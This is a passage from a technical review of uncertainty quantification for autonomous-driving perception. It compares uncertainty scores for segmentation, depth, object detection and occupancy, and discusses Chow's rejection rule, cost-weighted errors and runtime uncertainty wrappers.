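| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.8% / 0.8% / 7.5% | 81% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 76.1% | 1.3% / 5.3% / 5.7% | 80% | 656 ms |
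| Sub-ensemble, ten decoders | 74.4% | 0.7% / 7.1% / 4.8% | 92% | 315 ms |
| Evidential network | 70.8% | 5.0% / 12.2% / 14.3% | 51% | 73 ms |

The overlap, flagging and time columns are for clear images. Overlap is the area that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, averaged over the classes.

A wrong pixel counts as flagged if its uncertainty is above the median for its image. Half of all pixels are above the median, so a score unrelated to errors would flag about 50% of wrong pixels, and the evidential network did only slightly better. Because each image has its own median, the test measures how well a score ranks pixels within an image, and a score could pass without rising in fog.

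Synthetic rain cut the ordinary network's overlap from 76.6% to 46.7%. The sub-ensemble had the best calibration on clear images but was worse than the ordinary network in both rain and fog. Test-time augmentation had the best calibration in rain but more than twice the ordinary network's calibration error in fog. The ranking of pixels by uncertainty held up better. In rain, the ordinary network still flagged 81% of its wrong pixels and the sub-ensemble flagged 83%. A manufacturer that wants to act on a fixed probability would have to test that probability separately in each kind of weather.

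On indoor photographs, the ordinary network flagged errors best but was the worst calibrated, so the ranking in the table may not hold for another dataset. The sub-ensemble took 315 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 metres in that time. Landgraf and colleagues calculated all these scores from the entropy of the final prediction, which measures total uncertainty, so the results cannot be used to determine whether a flagged pixel needs a better camera or more training images.

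### Obstacles that no class describes

Total entropy is a weak detector of unfamiliar objects, because the edge of an ordinary kerb can score as high as a crate that has fallen off a lorry. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews methods for finding such objects on the road. In its comparison on a benchmark of 327 images with 388 obstacles, softmax confidence had an area under the precision-recall curve of 15.7 out of 100, Monte Carlo dropout 4.9 and an ensemble 1.1. At the threshold that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels, the ensemble also flagged 77% of the normal ones.

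The best method, RbA, scored 95.1 and had to flag only 0.08%. It builds on a network that proposes whole regions and assigns each to a known class. RbA gives a high score to pixels that match no known class. Its training included foreign objects as examples of the unknown, but a version trained without them still scored 87.9.

The choice of network also matters. When Shoeb and colleagues used a newer pre-trained encoder, plain softmax entropy reached 42.7. Further training with foreign objects raised a similar score to 81.5 but lowered overlap on the normal classes by about two percentage points. They ask whether an object is still out-of-distribution once the network has trained on examples like it. An engineer may not mind if the network also reacts to objects unlike the examples.

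Good pixel scores don't guarantee that a method finds whole objects. On a second benchmark, which covers lost cargo, PixOOD had the highest pixel score, 85.1, but scored only 44.4 on an object measure that counts missed objects and false alarms. Another method, LR, had a slightly lower pixel score, 83.7, but scored 72.6 on the object measure. Yet LR had to flag every normal pixel to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. This is probably because it relies on a model that draws masks around regions when prompted, and an object without a prompt gets no mask.

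Small objects have little effect on pixel averages, and the benchmark also deletes predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a block 20 centimetres across at 50 metres covers about 44 pixels, so a method could find the block and receive no credit for it.

These benchmarks don't test the case of the dinosaur costume either. Shoeb and colleagues distinguish objects of an unknown class from anomalies, which are unusual members of a known class. A person in a costume is still a pedestrian, and so an anomaly in this sense. A high score on detecting lost cargo is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a system would detect that person.

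### Depth: a distance for every pixel

A single image does not determine distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. The network therefore relies on the sizes and layouts it learned in training. Kendall and Gal expected aleatoric uncertainty to be high for a featureless wall and low for a textured scene with strong vanishing lines. Epistemic uncertainty should be high where the objects, the camera or the range of distances differ from the training data. The dangerous deviation is "more", meaning that the network overestimates the distance. For example, if it estimates that a child 20 metres away is 31 metres away, the car brakes late.

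In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) added five uncertainty methods to DepthAnythingV2, a foundation model for depth estimation. They fine-tuned it separately on four datasets: indoor rooms, Cityscapes street scenes, aerial photographs and household objects for robotics. The table gives the share of pixels with wrong depth estimates that had above-median uncertainty, for the smallest of three encoders.

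| Method | Rooms | Streets | Aerial | Household objects | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Gaussian variance | 85% | 71% | 24% | 58% | 13 ms |
| Learned confidence | 37% | 62% | 48% | 48% | 13 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 70% | 65% | 47% | 53% | 37 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69% | 53% | 67% | 56% | 128 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 60% | 42% | 65% | 56% | 40 ms |

The learned variance comes from the Gaussian loss and needs only one extra output, so it adds no measurable time. Landgraf and colleagues consider it the most promising method. It was best on three of the four datasets, and its depth estimates were about as good as the unmodified model's. On street scenes, the typical error rose from 7.1 to 7.7 metres with the smallest encoder and fell slightly with the largest.

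Its result on the aerial photographs was far worse than chance. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the large distances in these images inflated the loss. They had used the same training settings for all the datasets to make the comparison fair. A manufacturer that extends its car's use from city streets to fast roads also changes the range of distances, so it should repeat the test.

The household-object results come closest to testing unfamiliar input, because the model was trained on almost 50,000 synthetic images and tested on 457 real ones. With the smallest encoder, no method flagged more than 58% of the wrong pixels in this test, which is not much better than guessing.

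Even in the best result on street scenes, only 69% of the more certain half of the pixels had accurate distances, which Landgraf and colleagues defined as within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The invented car brakes fully at a reported distance of 15 metres and needs about 12 metres to stop. If the reported distance is 1.25 times the true one, the pedestrian is 15/1.25 = 12 metres away and the car has no margin left. The other 31% of these pixels have larger errors, and where their reported distances are too long, the car could hit the pedestrian.

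### What a single-pass variance leaves out

A single network with a learned variance supplies only the aleatoric term, which, as Kendall and Gal warned, cannot by itself identify unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose the network has trained almost entirely on images of adults. For adults who appear as tall in the image as the child does, its estimate of 31 metres is typically off by 1.5 metres, so it learns to report a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. It then gives the same estimate and standard deviation for the child, who is 20 metres away. The true distance is more than seven standard deviations from the estimate, even though the reported uncertainty is correct for the images the network has seen.

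A learned variance can still rise on unfamiliar input. In one of the indoor images, it was high at two open doors. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the five-metre limit they had set on distances in training, which left a gap in the training data. But nothing in the loss makes the variance rise outside that data, so an analyst cannot rely on it to do so.

An ensemble could estimate the missing epistemic uncertainty, unless all its members have learned the same typical height for a pedestrian. Landgraf and colleagues tested the five methods separately, so the gain from combining them for depth estimation is unknown.

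### Detection: class, box and existence

A detection can be uncertain in three ways. The object's *class* may be unclear, as with a person pushing a bicycle. The edges of its bounding *box* may be unclear, as with a child half hidden by a van. Its *existence* may also be in doubt, as when a shape in a shop window could be a person or a reflection. Each kind of uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. *CertainNet* (2021) was an early detector with separate uncertainties for an object's presence, location, dimensions and class. The separation helps because the car should react differently to an object that might be a pedestrian than to a definite pedestrian whose box may be too small.

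Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tried to keep the class and box uncertainties calibrated when conditions change. They used detectors that start with 900 *queries*, lists of numbers that the detector turns into possible objects, one per query. After training, they collected the final queries that had produced correct detections and fitted a probability density to them for each class. At runtime, a low density means the query resembles few of the objects the detector got right in training. The system can then correct the class score and the box variances according to the density, whereas an ordinary correction treats all inputs alike.

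They tested a six-camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The table shows the calibration error of the camera detector's class scores. *Isotonic regression* is a standard correction that maps each score to the share of correct detections observed at that score.

| Correction | Familiar conditions | Corrupted images | Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore |
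|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| The same, with query density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary correction. The density made a clear difference only in the new city, and even there the calibration error of the box positions fell only from 8.6% to 8.4%. On corrupted data, it reduced the calibration error of the LiDAR detector's positions more, from 5.3% to 4.0%. A simpler density model gave nearly the same results in 0.6 milliseconds instead of 9.

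Ensembles did badly in this study. A six-member ensemble had a slightly higher class calibration error than the single uncorrected camera detector, and detection accuracy fell from 38.3 to 33.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Combining the six detectors' outputs was difficult because software had to match the boxes that belonged to the same object, and it often merged neighbouring objects.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also removed every box that had no match from another ensemble member. This is a sensible way to suppress false alarms, but it discards the disagreement that matters most for the dinosaur costume. If only one member recognises the person, the ensemble outputs neither the person's box nor the epistemic uncertainty about it. A team using a detection ensemble should keep such boxes for its uncertainty score, even if the vehicle doesn't brake for them.

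### No box, no score

The most important deviation in detection is "no", where the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian, and therefore no score. A detector discards candidate boxes that score below its threshold, so the missed pedestrian either had a candidate box that was discarded or never had one.

This gap also affects calibration tests. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a test set and the detector draws 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.8. If 40 of the boxes are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet 60 pedestrians have no correct box. Beemelmanns and colleagues' class measure covers only boxes that pass the threshold, and their box measure covers only those that match a real object, so both can have good values however many people the detector missed.

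One possible remedy is to examine the discarded candidates. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) proposed, as future work, estimating the uncertainty of every candidate position and using it to derive the probability of a missed object. Query density is unlikely to be enough for this. It describes correctly detected objects, so a candidate on an empty road and a person in a costume could both have a low density because they differ from those objects.

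Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, changed what the network predicts. Their network assigns an intensity $\lambda$ to every point $\xi$ of the image, which gives the expected number of object centres per unit of area. The probability that a region $A$ contains no centre is then

$$P(A \text{ is free}) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right).$$

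If the intensity adds up to 0.03 over the road ahead, the road is free with a probability of 97%. The car can add the expected counts of neighbouring regions to compute this probability for any path it might take.

On Cityscapes, the calibration error for whether a random region of 1,000 pixels contained the centre of an object was between 0.001 and 0.003, depending on the network. But a person's arm can reach into the car's path while the centre of their bounding box lies outside it. On the stricter test of whether any box overlaps the region, the error was between 0.07 and 0.11. When Riedlinger and colleagues converted the scores of two standard detectors into probabilities of free space, the error was 0.99, almost the worst possible value.

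The new network detected objects less accurately than the standard detectors, scoring 49 to 56 against their 57 and 59. Calibration is also an incomplete test, because a network that gave every region the same average probability of being free would be perfectly calibrated but useless for braking. A manufacturer should therefore also count how often the probability drops where a pedestrian stands. Riedlinger and colleagues describe their estimate as aleatoric, so a network trained without examples of a costume can assign a low intensity to the person wearing it, unless the team adds an epistemic method.

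### Uncertainty for every part of the scene

*Occupancy prediction* also avoids boxes. It divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether something occupies each one and, if so, what. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses six cameras and 640,000 voxels with sides of half a metre. A voxel's aleatoric score is the entropy of its class probabilities. For the epistemic score, the method fits one normal distribution per class to the network's internal features on the training data, then measures how unlikely a new voxel's features are under these distributions.

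They tested whether the average epistemic score of a scene separates corrupted images from clean ones.

| Method | AUROC, all cameras corrupted | AUROC, front camera only | Time per scene | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble of five | 0.70 | 0.55 | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
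| OCCUQ | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

The feature density was the best score and added only 0.03 seconds, but a threshold that caught 95% of the corrupted scenes would also flag 56% of the clean ones. When only the front camera was corrupted, every method performed close to chance. The test also covered only the detection of damaged images, not of wrong predictions. Heidrich and colleagues show a construction site where the score was high around rare road signs, but they had no labelled data for testing unfamiliar objects voxel by voxel.

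An uncertainty score can also come from the sensor data instead of the prediction. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *UECP*, trained a network to estimate how few laser points fall in each 40-centimetre square around a vehicle, and used this estimate to decide how much to trust data from other vehicles. They point out that thresholds on ordinary confidence can discard weak signals that several vehicles share, causing missed objects. The resulting map has a value everywhere, including where the detector finds nothing, but it measures only how well the laser covers a place. Someone in a dinosaur costume reflects plenty of laser light, so the map would show low uncertainty there even if the detector missed them.

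### Pooling many scores into one

The controller cannot act on two million pixels separately, so engineers have to pool the pixels' uncertainty scores into one number for an object or for the road ahead. Averaging is the obvious method, but it can hide high uncertainty in the few pixels that show a pedestrian.

Suppose the road ahead fills 100,000 pixels, and a pedestrian 50 metres away covers 1,000 of them. The network can't decide whether these pixels show a person, so each has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The other pixels have 0.02 nats on a dry road and 0.05 on a wet one. The average for the dry road with the pedestrian is

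$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.69 + 99{,}000 \times 0.02}{100{,}000} = 0.027 \text{ nats}.$$

If the car brakes gently above 0.04 nats, it slows down for the empty, wet road and drives on towards the pedestrian.

Taking the highest uncertainty of any single pixel instead would catch the pedestrian but also react to the edge of every lane marking, where high aleatoric uncertainty is normal. A better rule averages the uncertainty over a pedestrian-sized window, here 17 by 57 pixels, at each position across the road and keeps the highest average. The table assumes that each frame also contains one lane-marking edge, two pixels wide, that crosses a window from top to bottom.

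| Frame | Average over the road | Highest pixel | Highest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, dry road | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Empty, wet road | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Dry road with a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the window distinguishes the road with the pedestrian from the two empty roads. Its size has to change with distance, since the same person is five times as wide in the image at 10 metres as at 50 metres.

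Multiplying the pixels' probabilities of being road errs in the opposite direction. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% probability of being road, the product is 0.37, so a clear stretch of road seems more likely to be blocked than free. The calculation treats the pixels as independent, although one object or one mistake affects many of them. Riedlinger and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.06 to 0.22 for this method on regions of 1,000 pixels. Temperature scaling did not bring these errors close to those of the intensity method.

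The pixel distances in a detection box should be pooled by taking the median rather than the average. If a child at 20 metres fills 60% of the box and a wall at 60 metres fills the rest, the median is 20 metres, while the average is 36. Treating pixel errors as independent can also understate the uncertainty of the pooled distance. With a standard deviation of 2 metres per pixel, the average of 1,000 independent pixels would have a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres. But a network that misestimates a child's height gets all the child's pixels wrong in the same direction, so the engineer should keep a figure close to 2 metres unless tests on measured distances support a smaller one.

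## Which uncertainty score best predicts hazardous misclassifications

Suppose the car's engineers can flag one frame in a hundred as too doubtful to act on, and they want to flag the frames where the detector misses a person. They can choose frames by softmax confidence, entropy, mutual information or distance in feature space. Theory and most experiments suggest that softmax confidence, which also takes the least compute, best predicts errors in general. There is less evidence about the errors that injure people, and some of it is contradictory.

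### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and setting the input aside costs $d$, the classifier should set it aside when

$$1 - \max_c p_c > d,$$

where $p_c$ is the true probability of class $c$. The left side is the chance that the most probable answer is wrong, so it is also the average cost of answering. It gives the best order for setting inputs aside, too. If a system kept a frame with a 30% chance of error and set aside one with a 10% chance, swapping them would lower the expected number of errors without adding a flag.

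When the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally serious, no score predicts misclassifications better than softmax confidence, and others can do worse. Entropy ranks frames in the same order as confidence when there are two classes, but not always when there are three. A frame with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one with 60%, 20% and 20% has 0.95 nats, so ranking by entropy would set the second frame aside first, although the first is more likely to be wrong. Mutual information can rank frames even less accurately. If two models both give a pedestrian 60%, their answer is wrong 40% of the time and the mutual information is zero. If they give 99% and 71%, which average 85%, their answer is wrong only 15% of the time, but the mutual information is higher, at 0.09 nats.

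Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise conclude that an epistemic score adds nothing when a classifier has learned the true probabilities. Real networks have not learned them, but that alone does not make an epistemic score useful. For example, a two-class detector that is overconfident in the same way everywhere still ranks its frames correctly by their probability of misclassification.

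*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves a more exact condition for scores that measure how a prediction reacts to small changes in the image. Such a score can help only if images with identical network outputs tend to get different scores depending on whether the network classified them correctly. The same argument applies to mutual information. Suppose an ensemble assigns an average pedestrian probability of 1% to both an empty road and a person in a dinosaur costume. Confidence cannot separate the two frames, but mutual information can if the ensemble members disagree more about the costume than about the road.

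### When a miss costs more than a needless stop

Chow's rule in this form weights all errors equally. Suppose a frame has a 5% chance of containing a pedestrian, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, while stopping has an expected loss of 0.95. Stopping is therefore the better decision, even though the classifier is 95% confident that there is no pedestrian.

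If a miss is $R$ times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds $1/(1+R)$. This threshold is 4.8% for a ratio of 20 and 0.1% for a ratio of 1,000. Chow's reasoning still applies if the engineer replaces the probability of error with the expected loss of the best action. For example, if the ratio is 1,000 and setting a frame aside is 0.2 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should drive on when the probability of a pedestrian is below 0.02%, stop when it is above 80%, and set the frame aside when it is in between.

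Ranking by confidence gives the wrong order here. It treats "pedestrian" at 60% confidence as more doubtful than "no pedestrian" at 95%, even though acting on the first output has the lower expected loss, at 0.4. With more than two classes, confidence also leaves out how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, describe two eye photographs that a network grades as healthy with 60% probability. The confidence is the same for both, but the other 40% goes to a mild condition in one case and to a condition that needs treatment in the other.

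*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the unequal harm of different errors a first-order concern in evaluating classifiers. Accounting for it is hard in practice because the team must defend the ratio of 1,000 and check that the detector's probabilities are accurate at around 0.1%, where 10,000 frames contain only about ten pedestrians. An epistemic score could be most useful for these nearly certain frames, where a small error in the probability changes the decision.

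### Errors of every kind on familiar data

The early experiments, beginning with Hendrycks and Gimpel's, are consistent with the theory. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax confidence with a range of later methods and found that softmax confidence performed best overall. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, most methods ranked errors about as well as an ordinary network.

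Three studies from 2026 compare confidence directly with mutual information. Turkoglu and colleagues used photographs in 100 classes. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues used 5,000 ultrasound images of benign and malignant lumps. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Maheshwari and Raina gave a small audio-language model 1,187 multiple-choice questions about music. They had no ensemble, so they ran the model four times, with the answers in a different order each time, and treated the runs as ensemble members.

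The table shows the error rate among the predictions a system keeps, averaged over every fraction of predictions it might keep. Lower is better, but values cannot be compared across rows because the tasks differ in difficulty.

| Study | Members | Softmax confidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkoglu and colleagues | Four separate networks | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | Singular value ensemble of four | 0.028 | 0.035 |
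| Sadib and colleagues | Five separate networks | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| Maheshwari and Raina | One model, four answer orders | 0.264 | 0.306 |

Confidence is the best predictor of errors in every row. In the first, 2.9% of the most certain 70% of predictions are wrong when ranked by confidence, and 4.6% when ranked by mutual information. Turkoglu and colleagues give the natural explanation that errors on familiar images have both aleatoric and epistemic causes, while mutual information covers only the epistemic ones. Their figures come from a single run. The thyroid result is firmer because its 95% intervals (0.027 to 0.035 for confidence, 0.039 to 0.051 for mutual information) do not overlap.

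The music study compared five scores. The average entropy of the four runs did best at 0.261, where lower is better, just ahead of confidence and total entropy at 0.264. The entropy of a single run scored 0.293, partly because one run answers fewer questions correctly than the average of four. Mutual information did worst, because the runs often disagreed on questions that their average still answered correctly. This disagreement reflects the model's sensitivity to the order of the answers, so the result is weak evidence about separately trained pedestrian detectors.

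Other additions to confidence have also given disappointing results. Kalita and Singh rotated, blurred, compressed or otherwise slightly altered each image and measured how much the prediction changed. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, this score had an AUROC of 0.819 for detecting errors, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long. Averaging the predictions over altered images was more useful than measuring how much they disagreed. On networks trained entirely on small photographs, the confidence of the averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single pass.

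In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature distance to confidence and entropy made error detection worse on images in ten classes. The most common errors were mistaking dogs for cats and cats for dogs. Such images are probably close to the training data, so a distance score is unlikely to flag them.

### When the data change

In theory, epistemic scores should work best on unfamiliar inputs, but the results there are mixed. Turkoglu and colleagues tested whether their scores could separate familiar photographs from those of another dataset. Mutual information had a slightly higher AUROC than total entropy for the ensemble of separate networks (0.825 against 0.819), but a lower one for the singular value ensemble (0.827 against 0.839). They still describe mutual information as the more informative score for this task, although it did better in only one of the two ensembles. The test also measured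 only how well the scores detect unfamiliar images, not wrong answers.

Detavernier and De Bock tested how well uncertainty scores predict errors on 14 small tabular datasets. They used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the input features as independent within each class. With ordinary training data, a single model's confidence predicted errors better than an ensemble's mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, on 11 of the 14 datasets. When they cut the training set to 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, confidence did better on only five. But the ensemble's total entropy then beat its mutual information on 13 of the 14, so the advantage over a single model seems to come from using an ensemble and not from isolating the epistemic part.

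The results for their second type of model, a forest of decision trees, complicate this reading. Even with ordinary training data, mutual information beat a single model's confidence on ten tables and total entropy on six. On one table of student results, the average accuracy of the predictions kept was 0.938 with mutual information and 0.875 with total entropy. The advantage of confidence therefore depends on the model as well as the data. A third kind of score, which measures how far a model's parameters can move before its answer changes, was often the best. It needs a calculation designed for each type of model, and Detavernier and De Bock leave its extension to image classifiers for future work.

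Confidence fails most clearly on images altered to cause errors. Kalita and Singh made tiny changes of this kind, and confidence separated the altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Their stability score reached 0.83. Stability also helped on images with added noise, but the gain did not carry over to types of change that were not used to fit the combined score.

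Sadib and colleagues applied only their mutual-information policy to the thyroid study's second dataset, which has images from a different source, so we can't tell whether confidence would have worked better there. They had fixed the threshold so that half of the original images would pass, but only 20.5% of the new ones did. After a further check on the predicted probability, 83.7% of the new images went to a radiologist. No malignant lump received a "no biopsy" suggestion, but only six images received that suggestion, and zero errors in six is compatible with a true error rate of up to 39%.

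### Why AUROC can hide missed pedestrians

Suppose a detector makes 100 errors on a test set: 10 are missed pedestrians and 90 would cause needless stops. Two uncertainty scores each flag 80 of the errors and raise the same number of false alarms.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops flagged, of 90 | 71 | 77 |
| Missed pedestrians flagged, of 10 | 9 | 3 |
| All errors flagged, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
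| Cost of the errors left, at 1,000 to 1 | 1,019 | 7,013 |

If the totals match in this way at every threshold, the two scores have the same AUROC, but the errors that score B leaves unflagged cause almost seven times as much harm. The AUROC also counts thresholds at which the car would flag half of all frames, which no manufacturer would choose.

A score can also have a high overall AUROC mostly because it detects the easy errors. Kalita and Singh looked separately at predictions with at least 90% confidence, which left about 600 images and 15 errors per run. The AUROC of the difference between the two highest raw outputs fell from 0.874 on all predictions to 0.773 on these. Label stability, one of the two components of their score, was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508. A detector that confidently overlooks the person in the dinosaur costume makes this kind of high-confidence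 error.

### Studies that count harm

Toure and Stephens study the problem closest to the car's. Their network sorts photographs of the retina into four grades of diabetic damage, the worst two of which need treatment. They withheld the most uncertain fifth of 7,948 test photographs, then counted how many of the remaining serious cases the network had graded as safe.

| Score used to withhold photographs | Remaining serious cases graded as safe |
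|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.9% |
| Total entropy | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Epistemic score for the serious grades | 30.2% |

The last score divides the mutual information approximately among the classes. If $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ and $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$ is its variance across models, the share of that class is

$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\bar p_k}.$$

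If two models give a pedestrian probabilities of 1% and 5%, the pedestrian's share of the uncertainty is 0.0067 nats and the empty road's is 0.0002. Dividing by the average probability keeps the shares of rare classes from becoming negligible. Toure and Stephens rank photographs by whichever of the two serious grades has the larger share.

The new score does better than confidence on dangerous errors but worse on errors of every kind. Averaged over every share of photographs kept, the overall error measure is 0.126 with confidence and 0.143 with the new score, so the best score for errors in general need not be the best for dangerous ones. The best score also depends on the estimator. With Monte Carlo dropout, the new score was only slightly better than mutual information, and a variant that detects when models shift probability between a safe and a serious grade did far better than either.

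The percentages in the table can mislead, however, because they can rise without the network missing any more serious cases. With nothing withheld, the network graded at least 655 of the 1,777 serious cases as healthy, or about 37%. Compared with that figure, withholding by confidence appears to make matters worse. The percentage probably rises because the network was most confident about healthy eyes. Withholding the least confident cases would then remove many serious cases that the network had recognised, which shrinks the denominator.

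Mutual information left 1,183 serious cases in the automated group, of which about 401 were missed. The new score left 1,293, of which about 390 were missed. The difference of 11 patients is much smaller than the gap between 33.9% and 30.2% suggests. Because each percentage is a share of a different number of serious cases, the numbers of patients left untreated under confidence and mutual information cannot be compared using the percentages alone.

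The thyroid study, which uses all malignant images as the denominator, instead points to confidence as the better score. At the same target for the share of images passing the uncertainty check, the policy based on mutual information gave a "no biopsy" suggestion for 14 of 3,574 malignant images (0.39%, 95% interval 0.08% to 0.70%), while the policy based on confidence did so for about five (0.14%, 95% interval 0.03% to 0.28%). The intervals overlap, and the policies differed in their probability limits as well as their uncertainty scores.

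Weighting errors by harm does not always change the ranking of uncertainty scores. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examined models that answer questions about medical images and sorted the questions into three levels of harm. Weights of 1, 3 and 9 left the order of the scores almost unchanged, but on one dataset they roughly halved the share of the weighted workload the system could handle with an error rate of at most 20%. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) assigned a cost to each example in five datasets. The cost of errors generally fell as the system set aside its least confident predictions, so confidence carries some information about costly errors. The test did not include an epistemic score for comparison.

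Of these studies, only the two on eyes and thyroids compare how well confidence and mutual information predict harmful errors. Their results conflict, and neither study concerns driving, so a manufacturer will have to run the comparison on its own detector.

### Comparing the scores on the car

The team should define a hazardous error before it calculates any score. For the invented car, this could be the detector outputting no box in five consecutive frames for a pedestrian who is less than 25 metres away and has any part of the body in the car's path. The count must include pedestrians who never had a candidate box. The team should count and weight needless hard braking separately.

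The test needs familiar recordings and several sets showing things the training data lacked, such as a new city, wet nights or people in costumes. The team should report each set separately, because a large familiar set would dominate an average. The team also needs separate recordings for choosing thresholds. Sadib and colleagues reserved 400 images for this in each round of testing.

Scores are comparable only at the same alarm rate. At ten frames per second, flagging 1% of frames means six flags a minute, and flagging 0.01% means one about every 17 minutes. The team picks a rate that suits what the car will do after a flag, sets each score's threshold to give that rate, and counts how many hazardous errors each score catches. On shifted recordings, the team should first count with the old thresholds to see how the car would behave, including any flood of alarms like the one in the thyroid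 study. It should then reset the thresholds to the chosen rate and count again to see which score ranks the errors better.

Hazardous errors are rare, so the intervals will be wide. If a score flags nine of ten missed pedestrians, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 55% to 99.7%. If it flags three, the interval is about 7% to 65%. These intervals overlap, but a paired comparison can use the fact that both scores were tested on the same ten people. If score A flagged all three that score B flagged and six more, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, if the scores were equally good. With 90 flagged out of 100, the interval for one score narrows to about 82% to 95%.

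Ten missed frames from one second of video show the same pedestrian, so the team should calculate its intervals by resampling whole recordings instead of frames. The thyroid images have a similar problem because the files contain no patient identifiers, so nobody can confirm that each image comes from a different person.

The team should first try the expected cost calculated from the calibrated pedestrian probability, since it needs no extra passes. The team can then fit a simple model on separate recordings that combines this cost with an epistemic score. When Kalita and Singh combined confidence with their stability measure in a similar way, the AUROC changed by 0.001. If the combination catches no more hazardous errors on the shifted recordings, the extra passes are not worth the delay. If it catches more, the team should confirm the gain on recordings it has not used yet, because the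 best of several scores on one test set will usually look better than it is.

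## Bounding the error probability at runtime with uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* is a separate module outside the model that puts an upper limit on how likely the model is to be wrong. A car's controller may need such a limit, for example that the detector errs in at most one in a hundred frames like the present one. Ensembles and evidential networks don't supply one, and a score can rank frames well without giving the probability that the detector is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper, with traffic-sign recognition as the example. All the studies of this kind of wrapper below involve researchers from Fraunhofer IESE, the German software engineering research institute where Kläs works.

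### How the wrapper arrives at a number

The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so a manufacturer can use it with a detector bought from a supplier. It sorts the causes of error into three groups, which Kläs (2018) describes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning Models*. *Model fit* covers the errors a model makes even on good inputs. *Input quality* covers the additional errors caused by rain, darkness or a dirty lens. *Scope compliance* concerns the chance that the model is running outside the conditions the team built and tested it for, as when a recogniser of German traffic signs is used on an American road.

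For the pedestrian detector, the team would build the wrapper in four steps.

1. It chooses factors that make errors more likely and that the car can measure, such as rainfall, light and dirt on the lens.
2. It runs the detector on labelled recordings and fits a decision tree to the results. The algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates correct outputs from wrong ones, perhaps "Is it raining?", and then repeats the search within each branch. Every end point of the tree, or leaf, is a group of situations with a similar error rate.
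3. It counts the errors in each group again on fresh recordings that represent normal operation. The first recordings would give rates that are too low, because the algorithm chose its questions to suit them.
4. It converts each count into an upper bound at a chosen level of confidence.

At runtime, the wrapper reads the sensors, follows the decision tree's questions to a leaf and outputs that leaf's bound on the error probability. This takes a few comparisons and no extra pass through the network. An engineer can also read the tree and object to a question that makes no sense.

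Kläs argues for keeping this calculation out of the network. Knowing that an image has low resolution helps predict whether the network will be wrong, but training tends to discard that information because it does not help the network recognise the object in the image.

Scope needs separate treatment because nobody can collect representative data from everywhere the car is not supposed to be. Kläs and Sembach therefore assume the worst, that every output outside the scope is wrong. An output can then be correct only if the car is within the scope and the detector gets the frame right. If $u_s$ is the probability of being outside the scope and $u_q$ is the bound for the current group, the combined bound is

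$$u = 1 - (1-u_s)(1-u_q).$$

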